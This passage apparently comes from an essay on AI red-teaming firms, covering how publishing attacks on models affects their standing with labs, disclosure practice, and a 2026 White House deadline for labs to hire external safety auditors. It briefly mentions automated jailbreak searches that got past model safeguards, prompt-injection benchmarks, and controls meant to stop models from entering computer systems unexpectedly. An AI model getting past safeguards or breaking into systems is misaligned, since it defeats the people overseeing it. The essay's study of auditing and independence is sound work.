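Kolter's career offers better evidence that published attacks can impress a lab. In 2023 his team showed that an automated search could get past the safeguards of existing models. When OpenAI announced that he was joining its board, it listed this research among his achievements. But Kolter was already a well-known professor, and his team had contributed a new method. A launch-day post that applies an old technique to a new model is much less likely to impress a lab.

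Cases of a firm losing work because of a public attack would be harder to document. A lab can let a contract expire without giving a reason, and under terms like OpenAI's the firm may not be free to discuss the contract. A lack of public complaints would therefore be weak evidence that such losses are rare. Some firms may also soften their posts in advance to avoid losing work, which would leave no trace.

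How a firm publishes probably matters more than whether it publishes. A lab has little reason to resent a report if it received the report early and the report names the exact version tested and doesn't exaggerate. In the Fable 5 dispute, an alarming account of a finding reached officials before the lab had much chance to answer it. After that, labs may well prefer to work with firms that tell them first.

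### The deadline to hire auditors

In September 2026 six companies promised the White House that they would have outsiders assess their safety controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* reports that the government announced no way to enforce the agreement. When the White House added dates on 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

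The deadline covers only hiring, and Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The planned controls are mainly meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. That is closer to the UK AI Security Institute's simulated supply-chain attacks than to a jailbreak, so a firm known for getting forbidden answers would have to show that it can do this work too.

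As Desai (2026) complains in *Schellman CEO*, the agreement doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited assessments of AI systems and would benefit from stricter entry rules. But Desai is right to warn about firms that assess controls they helped to design. For example, if Gray Swan audited Anthropic's defences against prompt injection, it would have to judge evidence from a benchmark the two companies built together.

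Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that some White House officials and AI executives consider the existing evaluators too close to the leading labs. METR says it takes no money from those labs, but critics still objected to its investigation of an incident involving OpenAI because one of the lead investigators is married to Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board. METR said he did so only after the investigation ended. A firm that had publicly embarrassed a lab could benefit from such concerns, because it would find it easier to show its distance and a favourable report from it would be more credible.

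But the labs choose and pay the auditors, and the agreement does not require them to consider a critic. They could hire a large contractor such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients, or an assurance company such as Schellman. Desai argues that technical evaluators and assurance professionals have different skills and that an audit needs both. A testing firm might therefore get part of the work as a subcontractor, with even less say over what the public sees.

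Government testers wouldn't necessarily be more independent. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US centre, now called CAISSI, had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House also set the deadline and wants the agreement to look successful.

A testing firm that agrees to audit a lab's models will probably have to stop publishing its own attacks on them, at least for a while. Its attacks on the lab's competitors will also look less impartial, even if it planned them long before the audit. Before signing, the firm should ask for the right to publish a summary that includes serious unresolved findings, to say who paid and what the audit left out, and to resign publicly if the lab narrows the work to avoid a bad result. Otherwise, the lab could advertise the firm's reputation for independence while keeping the firm's criticism private.
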